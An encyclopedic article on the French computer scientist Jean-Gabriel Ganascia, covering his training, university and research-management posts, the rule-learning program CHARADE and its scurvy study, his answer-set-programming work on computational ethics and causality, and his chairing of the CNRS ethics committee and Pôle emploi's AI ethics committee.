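# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia: career, research and public role in French AI ethics

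## Education, university posts and honours

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is a French computer scientist and philosopher, and professor emeritus at Sorbonne Université in Paris. He began researching artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 1980s, working on programs that learn rules from examples, and later worked on programs that model ethical reasoning. From 2016 to 2021 he chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS (Centre national de la recherche scientifique), France's national research organisation. He has also written about a dozen books for general readers, including *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017), in which he rejects the prediction that machines will surpass human intelligence and escape human control.

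His career matters to the French debate on AI because he entered the debate as an AI researcher. When he became chair of the CNRS committee, he had been building AI programs for more than thirty years, and for part of the 1990s he had run the body through which French public institutions jointly funded cognitive science.

Much of his technical work belongs to symbolic AI, which uses explicit facts and rules that a person can read. A medical program of this kind might hold the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written instructions. Most machine learning programs today, including the language models behind chatbots, store what they have learned as numerical weights, which people cannot simply read as rules. Symbolic machine learning also starts from examples but produces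 readable rules.

Most of the dated facts about Ganascia's life come from short biographical notes on the websites of research projects, magazines and event organisers. He probably supplied most of these notes himself, since they repeat the same phrases. The fullest independent account, in *Les sciences cognitives en France* by the historian of science Brigitte Chamak (2004), covers only what he did in the 1990s.

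### Training

Ganascia first studied mathematics and physics to become an engineer, according to the note on the website Technology and Society. He took a degree in physics at Orsay, south of Paris, and a DEA in theoretical acoustics at Université Paris VI. The DEA (*diplôme d'études approfondies*) was a one-year postgraduate diploma taken before a doctorate, roughly equivalent to the second year of a master's today. His published CVs give no year for either qualification.

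On the CV he gave to How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?, a research project with which he cooperates, Ganascia lists a master's in AI from Paris VI and a bachelor's in philosophy from Paris I (Panthéon-Sorbonne), both in 1980, and a master's in philosophy from Paris I in 1981. The AI degree was another DEA, in AI and pattern recognition. Paris VI was a natural place to study AI because Jacques Pitrat, one of the French pioneers of symbolic AI, had taught it there since 1967.

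Ganascia's formal training in philosophy ended with a master's degree, and both his theses and his chair were in computer science. *De l’intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques* (Stephan-Eloise Gras, 2014), an interview with him and the historian of religions Milad Doueihi, still introduces him as "philosophe et informaticien".

He returned to Orsay for his research degrees at Université Paris-Sud. He defended a doctorate on knowledge-based systems there in 1983 and a *thèse d'État* on symbolic learning in 1987, according to his contributor profile in the magazine Polytechnique Insights. The *thèse d'État* was a higher doctorate, a second and much longer thesis that qualified its holder for a professorship. France has since replaced it with the *habilitation*.

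A knowledge-based system stores what a specialist knows as facts and if-then rules, and a separate part of the program chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. Somebody has to write those rules, but specialists often find it hard to spell out what they know. Symbolic learning addresses this difficulty by having a program work out the rules from cases the specialist has already decided. In his 2008 lecture *Apprentissage artificiel*, Ganascia counted the disappointment with expert systems, the best-known kind of knowledge-based system, among AI's failed short-term predictions. The lecture honoured Yves Kodratoff, a leading figure in early French machine learning research. In it, Ganascia called the years 1980 to 1990 "l'époque homérique" (the Homeric age) and recalled the summer schools at Bonas, where researchers worked on constructing programs from examples. He also recalled a spring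 school on machine learning in 1983, the year usually given for his own doctorate.

Ganascia's published CVs list neither a supervisor nor the title of either thesis. Kodratoff may have supervised him, but Ganascia does not say so in his slides.

The year of the first thesis is also slightly uncertain. London Speaker Bureau, an agency that books him for talks, dates it to 1982, but 1983 has better support. The agency calls it a *docteur-ingénieur* thesis. This was a separate French doctorate for engineers, and the "PhD" on his English CV may be a loose translation of it. The agency also places both theses at Université Paris-Saclay, which is consistent with Paris-Sud because Paris-Saclay has since absorbed it.

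His profile at IRMA, an association for information management, goes further, describing the 1987 thesis as "a pioneering work on the algebraic framework" behind association rule extraction. An association rule records that cases with certain features tend to have another feature as well, for example that shoppers who buy pasta and tomatoes usually also buy cheese. Data miners widely adopted such rules in the 1990s. The algebraic part of the claim is believable, since he presented the rule-learning program CHARADE in 1987 and published two papers on the algebra of learning systems in 1993. Only his own notes describe the work as "pioneering".

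### University posts

In 1988, a year after his thèse d'État, Ganascia became a professor at Université Pierre et Marie Curie (UPMC), the official name of Paris VI. He gives that year in the biographical note to the lecture text *Ethique et technologies de l’information* (2005), as does the CNRS. He taught computer science, AI and cognitive science. UPMC merged with the literary university Paris-Sorbonne in 2018 to form Sorbonne Université, so later notes place him there although he never moved.

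For twelve years he ran the DEA in AI and pattern recognition, which he had taken as a student. He later ran UPMC's side of a European master's programme in data mining and knowledge management. The source for both is the note on Technology and Society, which has no dates for either post.

Ganascia's research team at UPMC was called ACASA, which stands for cognitive agents and automated symbolic learning. He likes to point out that the letters also mean "house" in Portuguese. His CV says he has headed "the ACASA-LIP6 research group" since 1988, but LIP6, the university's computer science laboratory, was created only in January 1997, when UPMC merged two older laboratories, LAFORIA and MASI, with part of a third. The team may have begun in one of the older laboratories, or he may have given it the date of his professorship. Sorbonne Université and the CNRS now run LIP6 jointly. Ganascia still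 belongs to it, though by 2024 LIP6 no longer listed ACASA among its current teams.

Ganascia has published more than 350 papers according to his IRMA profile, and more than 500 according to a later OECD profile. CSAuthors, an online index of computer science papers, lists at least 139 published between 1984 and 2025. The figure of 500 is not an independent count, but it is not necessarily inflated, because a computer science index misses much of what a researcher publishes in philosophy, literary studies or French edited volumes.

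From 2011 he was also deputy director of OBVIL, a publicly funded "laboratory of excellence" in which computer scientists from LIP6 and literary scholars from Paris-Sorbonne used computers to study literature. His CV, Technology and Society, and the website of SCAI, Sorbonne Université's centre for AI, all list him as deputy director. Only London Speaker Bureau says he created and directed OBVIL, and deputy director is the more trustworthy title. He held the post until 2020 according to his CV, or 2021 according to London Speaker Bureau.

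None of these notes gives the date he retired from the chair, but he most likely became professor emeritus between 2022 and 2024. The agency's text, which lists no book of his later than 2022, still describes him as a professor, while the OECD introduced him as professor emeritus in 2024.

### Research management and the quarrel over cognitive science

Alongside his chair, Ganascia worked in research administration. According to his own 2005 account, he was *chargé de mission* in the CNRS department for engineering sciences from 1988 to 1992, carrying out specific assignments for its management. The English version at IRMA, "program leader in the CNRS executive", sounds more senior than the French title.

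His next post put him in the middle of a dispute between disciplines. Cognitive science studies how minds perceive, remember, reason and use language, and in the France of the late 1980s computer scientists and neurobiologists each wanted their own subject at its centre. Chamak reconstructs the dispute from reports written for the CNRS and the research ministry. In 1989 the ministry turned to the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, who built the field around the brain and gave computing a small place, as theory and without AI. The computer scientists protested. When the ministry's five-year programme ran out, it set up a temporary successor and this time chose a computer scientist, Ganascia, to direct it. (Some accounts of his career attach this programme to the CNRS. It was the ministry's, and its purpose was to prepare a merger with what the CNRS was doing.)

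The merger took effect in April 1995 as a *groupement d'intérêt scientifique* (scientific interest group). Its members were the ministry, the CNRS, the computer science institute Inria and the atomic energy commission (CEA). The transport research institute Inrets joined a year later. Ganascia directed the group, and the neurobiologist André Holley chaired its scientific council.

The plan Ganascia wrote after his appointment was largely about industry. He wanted cognitive science to serve publishing, human–computer interaction, image processing, robotics and the manufacture of complex systems such as trains, satellites and nuclear power stations. He approached Renault, Peugeot, Dassault, the national railways and the Paris transport authority, among others. He left out neuroscience, apart from brain imaging. Chamak, who interviewed him in May 1995, interprets his writings and remarks as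 showing a wish to have computer scientists recognised as researchers in their own right and to restore the standing of applied work. She adds that these aims suited a government that wanted public laboratories closer to companies.

It settled the matter only until 1999, when the ministry launched a new programme, Cognitique, and chose the linguist Catherine Fuchs to lead it.

Ganascia's 2005 note is the best guide to the dates, since he wrote it closest to the events and gave months for the interest group. He dates the ministry's programme from 1993 to 1994 and the group from April 1995 to April 2000. London Speaker Bureau gives 1992 to 1994 and 1995 to 2001. Chamak confirms that the group began in April 1995 but gives no end date. The CNRS credits Ganascia with both setting up and leading the group, which fits Chamak's account, given that the ministry had the merger in mind when it appointed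 him.

### Honours

Ganascia is a fellow of EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (formerly ECCAI), an umbrella body for national AI societies. The association started its fellowship in 1999 to recognise significant and sustained contributions to AI in Europe. According to the criteria quoted by CRIL (2015), a French computer science laboratory, candidates usually need at least a decade of contributions after the doctorate, which can be theoretical advances or unusual applications. Service to the association or its member societies also counts.

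According to EurAI's *How to apply to the Fellows program*, candidates must belong to a member society, and fellows may make up at most 3% of the total membership. This cap does not indicate how many nominations succeed. EurAI (2026) announced three new fellows, so the yearly intake can be very small.

Ganascia's published notes don't give the year of his own election, but it cannot be earlier than 1999. Technology and Society lists him as a fellow of ECCAI, the association's old name, and as an ordinary member of the CNRS ethics committee. He became the committee's chairman in September 2016, so he was almost certainly elected a fellow before then. A 2021 biographical note also lists him as a fellow of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association.

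In 2015 he became a senior member of the Institut Universitaire de France, which gives selected professors a lighter teaching load so that they can do more research. According to SCAI, the institute has honoured 2% of university professors. His term ran until 2020, and he is now an honorary member. Both his own notes and the CNRS mention the membership.

Ganascia has been a *chevalier* of the Légion d'honneur, the entry rank of France's highest order of merit, since 2019. The year comes from his SCAI profile, which also lists the Roberval prize for his book on the Singularity.

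Since 2019 he has chaired the steering committee of the CHEC (*Cycle des hautes études de la culture*), a course on cultural policy for senior civil servants and people from business. SCAI lists this under awards, but it is a working post, and Polytechnique Insights describes him as still holding it. London Speaker Bureau also lists the presidency of the French association for the advancement of science (AFAS), but gives no date.

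## Research: from learning rules to modelling ethical reasoning

### How CHARADE learns rules

Ganascia presented his rule-learning program CHARADE in 1987 at IJCAI, a leading international AI conference. It was also one of two learning techniques in his thèse d'État, *AGAPE et CHARADE*, which was about applying symbolic learning to building knowledge bases.

In *CHARADE* (1987), Ganascia describes a learning system that takes three inputs from the user: a description language, axioms and examples. The description language fixes the features an example can have and the values they can take. The axioms record how the features are related in meaning. For instance, an axiom might state that a "very hot" place is also "hot". Before learning, CHARADE applies the axioms to every example and adds whatever follows from them.

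It then generates possible rules and tests them, starting with general descriptions (a single feature) and moving to more specific ones (several features together). Ganascia organised this search with two Boolean lattices. A Boolean lattice is the collection of all the subsets of a set, arranged by which subset contains which. One lattice holds the combinations of features, and the other holds the combinations of examples. Each description picks out the examples that fit it, known as its cover. A rule "if A, then B" holds when every example in the cover of A is also in the cover of B:

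cover(A) ⊆ cover(B)

Corruble and Ganascia write in *Discovery of the Causes of Scurvy* (1993) that CHARADE by default discards a rule if any example matches its premises but contradicts its conclusion.

Five animals are enough to show how this works. (They are an illustration, not one of Ganascia's data sets.)

| Animal | Features |
|---|---|
| Sparrow | feathers, flies, lays eggs |
| Penguin | feathers, swims, lays eggs |
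| Bat | fur, flies |
| Dog | fur |
| Trout | swims, lays eggs |

"Feathers" covers the sparrow and the penguin. "Lays eggs" covers both of them and the trout, so "feathers implies eggs" holds. "Flies implies eggs" fails because the bat flies but doesn't lay eggs. "Swims implies eggs" fits all five animals, but it is false of dolphins. CHARADE would still accept it, because it tests rules only against the examples it has, and would drop it if the user added a dolphin.

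Searching from general to specific saves work. Once CHARADE has found that "feathers implies eggs" holds, it does not need to test "feathers and swims implies eggs", which must also hold. Some rules need two premises. "Flies and lays eggs implies feathers" holds in these examples, although neither premise is enough alone. But only the sparrow supports this rule, and it is false of most insects. The user can set CHARADE to reject rules that cover too few examples. A minimum of two would remove this rule but not the mistaken one about swimming, which covers both the penguin and the trout.

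Corruble and Ganascia compare CHARADE with ID3, a well-known program that learns decision trees. ID3 sorts each example down only one branch of a tree, while CHARADE keeps looking for other rules that cover the same example. This takes more computation but can produce several explanations of one case, which is useful to someone looking for new knowledge. In *Automatic Learning of a Production Rule System for Acoustic-Phonetic Decoding*, Caraty, Montacié and Rodet (1992) applied CHARADE outside medicine, testing it on sorting speech sounds into broad phonetic classes.

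### Did the thesis anticipate association rules?

CHARADE can be used to check the claim in his IRMA profile that the thesis pioneered the algebra behind association rules. Database research on mining such rules began to grow rapidly in 1993, with methods that keep a rule if enough records fit it (its support) and if its conclusion holds in a large enough share of the records that match its premise (its confidence).

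Association rule mining closely resembles CHARADE. By default, CHARADE in effect requires 100% confidence, and its minimum number of covered examples works as a support threshold. By 1993 it also had a "statistical" option that allowed rules with exceptions. The two-way mapping between features and examples, which mathematicians call a Galois connection, later proved useful for association rules as well. Real data can yield thousands or even millions of rules, many of them redundant. Pasquier, a computer scientist at Clermont-Ferrand, used the mapping to define smaller sets of rules from which all the others can be regenerated.

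So the thesis anticipated part of the mathematics. It is unclear whether it influenced the database researchers, and the profile mentions nobody who drew on it. Much of their achievement was also in searching very large databases quickly, whereas CHARADE's best-documented study used 25 cases. Ganascia returned to the mathematics in *Algebraic Structure of Some Learning Systems* (1993), but association rule mining was already under way by then, so any claim to priority depends on the 1987 work.

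### Scurvy, jazz and manuscripts

Those 25 cases were historical cases of scurvy, dated between 1602 and 1810, which Ganascia and his colleague Vincent Corruble took from a French medical encyclopaedia of 1880. They wanted to know why doctors had taken so long to identify the disease's cause, a lack of vitamin C, when sailors had known since the 15th century that fresh fruit and vegetables mattered. They described each case by up to ten features, including temperature, humidity, hygiene, diet and the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of the cases were recoveries, which gave CHARADE examples of people without the disease.

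In the first run, Corruble and Ganascia gave CHARADE no medical theory. It produced 12 rules, all of which matched explanations in the old medical literature. One rule, covering 13 cases, was that people who ate fresh fruit or vegetables had a severity of at most 2. Another, covering five cases, was that people who went without them had a severity of at least 2. Together these rules covered 18 of the 25 cases, more than any other explanation.

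None of the 12 rules mentioned humidity, although James Lind, the naval doctor famous for his 1753 treatise on scurvy, had considered damp air the main predisposing cause. Corruble and Ganascia suspected that doctors of the time had interpreted the evidence through a theory they already held. Many believed that the body had to sweat out its corrupted fluids, that damp air blocked the pores and kept the fluids in, and that acidic fruit cleaned them.

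They wrote this theory into the program as axioms and added two features that nobody had observed, the state of a person's perspiration and of their fluids. In the second run, CHARADE linked corrupted fluids to severe scurvy in nine cases and healthy fluids to mild or no scurvy in 14. These rules covered 23 cases, five more than the true explanation did.

Corruble and Ganascia treat the number of cases a theory covers as a sign of its explanatory power, and suggest that this is why damp air seemed so convincing for so long. Their list of cases suggests that the old theory covered more simply because it filled gaps in the record. The encyclopaedia records whether people ate fresh produce in only 18 cases. The fruit and vegetable rules fit all of them, so the old theory did no better there. In five of the other seven, all at sea, the axioms let CHARADE infer the state of the fluids, mostly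 from poor hygiene on board.

The experiment shows that a mistaken theory can hide a clear pattern in the data, but it cannot establish that Lind reasoned this way, because the researchers chose the axioms to see whether they would reproduce his mistake. They also had no other cases to test the rules on.

The work led to a journal article, *Induction and the discovery of the causes of scurvy* (1997), in which Corruble and Ganascia stress how much social and cultural surroundings shape the conclusions people draw from evidence. They had reached a similar result in *The Discovery of the Causes of Leprosy* (1996), where they simulated some of the steps that led doctors to understand leprosy and reproduced earlier mistakes by adding assumptions from archaic medicine.

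Ganascia's team also applied AI to the arts. In the 1990s he and Geber Ramalho worked on a program that created jazz bass lines by reusing fragments of human playing. The team built MEDITE for scholars who study writers' drafts. It aligns two versions of a text and marks what the author inserted, deleted, replaced or moved. They also wrote software that searches literary texts for passages borrowed from other authors. By the time Froidevaux (2016) interviewed him for *L'éthique au CNRS, à l'heure du numérique*, his research interests included literary computing and computational ethics, the modelling of ethical reasoning in a computer program.

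### Duties as rules with exceptions

Ganascia told Froidevaux that he had been interested in modelling ethical systems for about ten years. He had in mind consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, and deontological ethics, which judges them by whether they obey moral laws. Both have difficulty when duties conflict. For example, telling the truth may help murderers, and refusing to torture may mean losing information that could save lives.

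This reminded him of a familiar problem in AI. A knowledge base may contain the rules "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly", which contradict each other when applied to a penguin. In classical logic, new facts never invalidate an earlier conclusion, so AI researchers had developed non-monotonic logics, in which they can. Ganascia chose answer set programming, a way of writing rules with exceptions so that a solver can find every consistent set of conclusions.

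The key is the word "not", which Ganascia explains in his lecture slides *Reformulation et changement de représentation* as negation by failure, meaning that "not X" succeeds when the program cannot derive X. In the software he describes there, one program replaces the variables in the rules with every possible value, then another computes the sets of conclusions, called answer sets.

Kant's case of the murderer at the door shows what this makes possible. A murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and you consider lying. A simple version, written here for illustration, needs two rules, in which ":-" means "if":

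```
wrong   :- lie, not excused.
excused :- murderer_asks, truth_reveals_friend.
```

Suppose the only fact given to the program is that you lie. The solver cannot derive "excused", so "not excused" succeeds and it concludes that the lie is wrong. If we then add that the person asking is a murderer and that the truth would reveal your friend, the second rule makes the lie excused. The first rule no longer applies, so the solver withdraws its conclusion.

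The program has not discovered that such a lie is permissible, because whoever wrote the second rule had already decided that. Kant held that you must not lie even to the murderer, and a programmer who agreed with him would delete the rule. If the programmer wants to leave the question open, two other rules will do it:

```
tell_truth     :- not protect_friend.
protect_friend :- not tell_truth.
```

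The solver now returns two answer sets, one in which you tell the truth and one in which you protect your friend. The two sets reveal the conflict, but a person still has to decide which duty comes first.

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022), which Ganascia co-wrote, lists the moral principles that researchers have put into programs. In 2015, Ganascia worked on the principle of the least bad consequence, which rules out an action if its worst result is worse than anything the alternatives would bring. Someone has to rank the results before the principle can be applied. If a death is ranked as worse than a false belief, the principle forbids telling a murderer the truth about where to find the intended victim. Other papers by his group encoded utilitarian principles, codes of conduct and the doctrine of double effect, which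 permits some actions with bad side effects provided, among other conditions, that the bad effect is not the means to the good one.

### Working out who caused what

A program has to determine what caused what, whether it applies the doctrine of double effect or judges actions by their consequences. Sarmiento and colleagues argue that most earlier work in computational ethics took shortcuts in determining causes, and they use the trolley problem to show why this matters. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one.

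Some programs list the one death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, which makes the act look like shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after, and attribute every change to the person at the lever. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley arrives, these programs wrongly attribute that death to the person at the lever. The paper argues that it is better to encode only what the lever does to the trolley and let the program work out the rest of the causal chain.

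Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Ganascia had addressed this problem in 2018 in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*. Sarmiento and colleagues name that paper and one by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski as the first to define an actual cause in an action language. An actual cause is what caused a particular event, such as a specific fire, rather than what causes fires in general. An action language is a formal notation for describing the state of the world, the events that can change it and the conditions under which each event can happen.

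The 2022 paper extends this work to simultaneous events. Its main example is a village that takes its drinking water from a polluted river. Upstream, one factory makes connected speakers and another makes life-saving medicines. The plant that should treat the medicine factory's wastewater has broken down. Either factory's wastewater is enough to leave the village without water.

Suppose the speaker factory starts first. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Either factory would have polluted the water without the other, so by this test neither caused the harm, which is absurd.

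Sarmiento and colleagues instead use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and together were enough to produce the result, and if the set would not have been enough without it. When the speaker factory starts first, its wastewater cuts off the village before the medicine factory can, so only the speaker factory is a cause under the test. When both start together, each belongs to its own sufficient set, so both are causes.

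The most influential rival is Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, which also handles cases like these. Applying it means considering what would have happened if certain other events had been held fixed, even where this breaks the model's own laws. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this brings non-factual considerations into a factual question. They prefer the NESS test partly because of Wright's view that causation is purely factual, and that lawyers should keep it separate from the policy judgements they make at other stages of deciding liability. Someone who rejects that separation has less reason to prefer the test.

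The formal result is narrower. The paper translates its version of the NESS test into a logic program and proves that the translation is sound and complete, meaning that the program finds every cause the definition recognises and no others. This guarantee is useful because an error in the code could otherwise be mistaken for a moral judgement, but it doesn't establish that the definition is right. The proof also applies only to a simplified world in which time moves in steps and the outcome of every event is certain.

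Finding a cause does not settle who is to blame, either. The medicines save lives, the speaker factory may employ much of the village, and one of the factories may have permission to discharge its waste. People have to decide which of these facts belong in the model. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether to make a vaccine compulsory. Its answer should change if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and change again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. The researchers accept that existing programs are still far from handling real situations this complex.

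### When the encoding changes the answer

The two factories are a case of overdetermination, in which more than one event would have been enough to cause the result. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, give a precise test for it. A labelled transition system is a map of the possible states of the world, with arrows showing which events lead from one state to another. To test a pair of events, a program runs through the story four times: as it happened, without the first event, without the second, and without either. If the result disappears only when both events are missing, they overdetermine it. The running time is proportional to the number of steps in the story.

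The authors then distinguish six types, according to what happens to the slower of the two causal chains:

| Type | What happens to the second chain |
|---|---|
| Early preemption | An event in the first chain interrupts it |
| Late preemption | The result itself interrupts it |
| Symmetric | It finishes at the same time and meets the same condition |
| Trumping | It finishes later and meets the same condition |
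| Synchronous duplicative | It finishes at the same time and meets a different condition |
| Asynchronous duplicative | It finishes later and meets a different condition |

With these types, researchers can prove how a definition of causation treats a whole class of cases, where they used to compare it with their intuitions one example at a time. But the type of a case can depend on how they model it. Suppose a bridge collapses into a river and a boat stops. Another bridge further along has also collapsed. If researchers model the boat as stopping because there is an obstacle in front of it, the case is late preemption, because the boat never reaches the second bridge. If they model it as stopping because the river is blocked, and the second bridge fell later, the case is trumping. If they model a blockage by each bridge as a separate condition, the case is duplicative.

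The choice can affect who counts as a cause. In another of their examples, two people close separate switches on an electric circuit, one after the other, and either switch is enough to electrocute a person strapped into a chair. If the programmer includes a condition that the victim must be alive to be electrocuted, the first switch preempts the second. If the programmer leaves that condition out, the case can become duplicative. Under a definition that counts only the first event as a cause in preemption cases, but both events in duplicative ones, the second person would then also be a cause.

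## The ethics committees and what they could do

### From Alexandria to COMETS

Ganascia's interest in the ethics of computing predates his ethical-reasoning programs. It began almost by accident in 2002, when the Mouvement universel de la responsabilité scientifique, an association concerned with scientists' responsibility, invited him to a conference on the ethics of science at the new library in Alexandria, Egypt. He told Froidevaux in 2016 that he accepted more for the trip than for the subject. At the time, he thought ethics was a problem for biologists, doctors, chemists and physicists, and that computer scientists worked only for the good of all.

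Preparing the talk changed his mind, because he realised that the spread of information technology raised questions of its own and that researchers abroad were already studying them. Some computer scientists' alarming predictions about machines also irritated him. After the conference he started a project on the ethics of information technology within a CNRS programme, organised classes on the subject for a Paris doctoral school, and helped write a November 2009 report on research ethics in the field.

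The report had eight authors, with Joseph Mariani as coordinator. Four of them, including Mariani, were then members of COMETS, the CNRS ethics committee, which approved the text. Ganascia was not yet a member. While finishing the report, the group discovered that the head of Inria had asked another group, including Claude Kirchner and Gilles Dowek, for a report on the same questions. The two groups met and presented their reports together in Paris on 11 January 2010.

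They agreed that digital science needed an ethics committee. This led to CERNA, the research ethics committee of Allistene, the alliance of French digital research bodies. Ganascia became a member of the committee. The idea was not his alone, as the Inria report of May 2009 already had the creation of such a committee in its title.

A few years later the physicist Michèle Leduc, who chaired COMETS from 2012 to 2016, was looking for a successor. Ganascia says she approached him because he was a computer scientist. She had noticed how many current ethical questions involved computing, among them data sharing, open-access publishing and websites such as PubPeer, where scientists criticise published papers. She also knew him well, since he had been a member of COMETS during her term. She stayed on as an ordinary member while he was chair.

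### What COMETS can and cannot do

COMETS, created in 1994, is an independent advisory body. According to COMETS's *CNRS ethics committee*, the CNRS board of trustees appoints its chair and 12 members, who come from across the organisation's disciplines. The trustees, the CNRS scientific board and the CNRS president can refer questions to it, and it can take up questions on its own initiative.

COMETS can answer an urgent question with a short statement of principle after discussing it in a full meeting. For larger subjects, it consults outside experts and drafts a longer opinion, which it publishes once the members have discussed and approved it together.

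Ganascia told Froidevaux that COMETS has only moral force, which depends on its arguments. It cannot give orders, approve research projects, judge individual cases or intervene in scientific controversies.

COMETS does different work from review boards and integrity officers. If a researcher wanted to record elderly people talking to a robot, for example, a review board would examine her plan before she started, including how she meant to obtain consent. If a colleague later accused her of inventing the recordings, an integrity officer would handle the case. COMETS would do neither, but it could publish an opinion on what researchers in general owe to people who take part in experiments with robots.

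Review boards have more direct power because funding can depend on them. Ganascia traced them to the US National Institutes of Health, which required the projects it funded to follow ethical rules but left the checking to the institutions that ran the laboratories. The European Commission has adopted a similar approach. Its ethics reviewers examine projects that have already passed scientific evaluation, and if they find a problem, the researchers must appoint an ethics adviser or submit the project to a review board. The CNRS once had a review board for the life sciences, but in 2016 it was still considering how to set up such boards.

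Froidevaux asked Ganascia whether these committees, reports and recommendations had any real effect on research. He replied that they had, and pointed to consent forms, strict rules on animal experiments, the Commission's reviewers and the appointment of integrity officers. These are mostly procedures that researchers have to follow, and he did not mention any COMETS opinion.

COMETS has had some influence, however. It helped draft and promote the national charter for research integrity, which the CNRS, Inria, the medical research institute Inserm and the conference of university presidents signed in 2015. It also wrote a guide to good research practice that the CNRS now shares with the university presidents. Most of this work took place under Leduc.

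### The opinions of 2016 to 2021

When he became chair, Ganascia wanted COMETS to look beyond research integrity, which he thought the previous committee had covered well. He proposed asking whether researchers were still free to choose their subjects when so much of their funding came through specific projects, and whether some research was too dangerous to pursue. He also suggested work on synthetic biology, climate science, the use of mass data, cryptography and driverless vehicles.

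The committee followed this programme only in part. COMETS lists nine opinions from 2017 to 2021 among its most notable. Three concern conduct within research: plagiarism (2017), sexual harassment in laboratories (2018) and conflicts of interest (2019). Others cover scientists' response to "post-truth" politics and publishing in the age of open science.

*Liberté de la recherche, responsabilité scientifique et principe de précaution* (2018) is the closest to his own proposals. It covers the freedom of research, scientific responsibility and the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists have established that it is real. The principle creates a difficulty for a research organisation, because finding out whether a risk is real may require the research that people fear. COMETS returned to the subject in 2021 with *Science, risques et principe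 de précaution*.

*Communication scientifique en période de crise sanitaire* (Scientific communication in a health crisis), the other opinion of 2021, came out during the Covid-19 pandemic, when scientists were disagreeing in public about treatments. COMETS could advise researchers on how to present uncertain results, but its mandate did not allow it to decide whether a treatment worked or whether a particular scientist had broken the rules.

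None of the nine titles mentions AI, even though Leduc had wanted a computer scientist as chair. In April 2023, after the lawyer Christine Noiville had succeeded Ganascia as chair, the committee was working on robots, among other subjects.

These opinions were the collective work of a committee whose members during Ganascia's term included an economist, a doctor, an anthropologist, a geophysicist, a literary scholar and a specialist in private law. The effect of the opinions is hard to establish. COMETS counts 45 opinions and 312 recommendations over 30 years, but these figures do not show how many recommendations the CNRS followed.

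Ganascia also served on the national pilot committee on digital ethics. The government created a permanent successor by a decree of 23 May 2024, and the Premier ministre (2025) appointed its members the following year. Kirchner, from the Inria group of 2009, was its chair by January 2026, according to a conference programme from Panthéon-Sorbonne (2026).

### Predictions that make themselves true

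In a discussion with Froidevaux about ethics training for doctoral students, Ganascia said he thought it should involve debate rather than a list of rules. He argued that computer scientists have to prove their algorithms are correct, but should also ask whether people are using them legitimately. Learning programs become dangerous when people choose the variables badly or apply the results far beyond the examples the programs learned from. Stock market models, for instance, can fail in a crash because they learned from ordinary trading.

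His main example was the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory – Revised), a questionnaire which he said was used in the United States to estimate offenders' risk of committing another crime. Courts gave harsher sentences to those with higher scores. People from poor neighbourhoods scored higher because the police were more likely to have arrested them before, even if they had done nothing wrong. A harsher sentence made it harder for them to find work, which made them more likely to reoffend. Ganascia called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

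The example combines a flaw in the data with a feedback loop. Arrest records reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. The loop can hide this flaw, because anyone who later checks the predictions will find that many people rated as high risks did reoffend. The example shows how such a loop can arise, but Ganascia gave no figures on how strong it is in practice.

### Pôle emploi's committee and charter

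In February 2021 the French public employment agency, Pôle emploi, set up an ethics committee on AI. The agency, which became France Travail in 2024, helps people find work and checks whether they are looking for it. Pôle emploi (2021) described the committee as external and independent. It said the committee could give opinions and recommendations on the agency's plans, but did not give it the power to stop a project.

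The committee had 11 members. Ganascia and Kirchner were its two ethics experts, alongside a computer scientist, a lawyer, two specialists in employment and a representative of an association of unemployed people. The other four came from the agency's own board: two trade unionists, an employers' representative and a government official. The board members gave unions and employers a voice, but their presence meant that the committee was only partly "external".

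In April 2022 Pôle emploi published a charter for ethical AI with seven commitments. The agency described it as the result of collaboration and consultation.

| Commitment | What the agency promised |
|---|---|
| Purpose and legitimacy | To use AI only to serve the legitimate interests of staff and users, or to fight malicious practices against them, the agency or its funders |
| People at the centre | To let users ask a member of staff for help or an explanation |
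| Fairness and non-discrimination | To limit bias and monitor the quality of the data |
| Freedom of choice | To let users reject a program's advice, and to have a person consider appeals against automated decisions |
| Transparency | To tell users when they are dealing with AI, and to explain which data and factors shaped a result |
| Security | To protect personal data and guard against attacks |
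| Environmental impact | To keep the environmental cost of AI as low as possible |

Under the freedom-of-choice heading, the agency also undertook to limit fully automated decisions to routine tasks that do not involve human responsibility.

The Japanese labour research institute JILPT reports that the ethics committee assesses each of the agency's AI projects against these commitments, while a separate investment committee checks compliance and judges each project's value. JILPT names Ganascia as the ethics committee's chair, citing a France Travail web page of 1 May 2025. He may have held the post from the start, but the agency's 2021 announcement does not name a chair.

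### Unions, advisers and checks on jobseekers

Union criticism grew as the agency introduced generative AI. In 2024 it began testing several tools in two regions. They included ChatFT, which answers advisers' questions about the rules and drafts emails, and MatchFT, which puts employers and candidates in touch. The agency's Solidaires branch argued in a leaflet, *IA et algorithme de profilage…. Notre perte se profile !*, that advisers were training systems that would devalue their own jobs. It also objected to programs that score jobseekers for suspected fraud or employability. The leaflet quoted the director general's answer that the tools support advisers' decisions and free them from paperwork to spend more time with jobseekers.

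The agency spent nearly €15 million on AI tools for its staff in 2025, according to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). JILPT reports that 56% of staff use generative AI at work, and that 73% of those users think it has a positive effect. But it also reports that AI creates extra work for staff, who have to correct job advertisements by hand when LegO, a program that checks them for illegal content, flags them as non-compliant. These findings do not show whether advisers save time overall.

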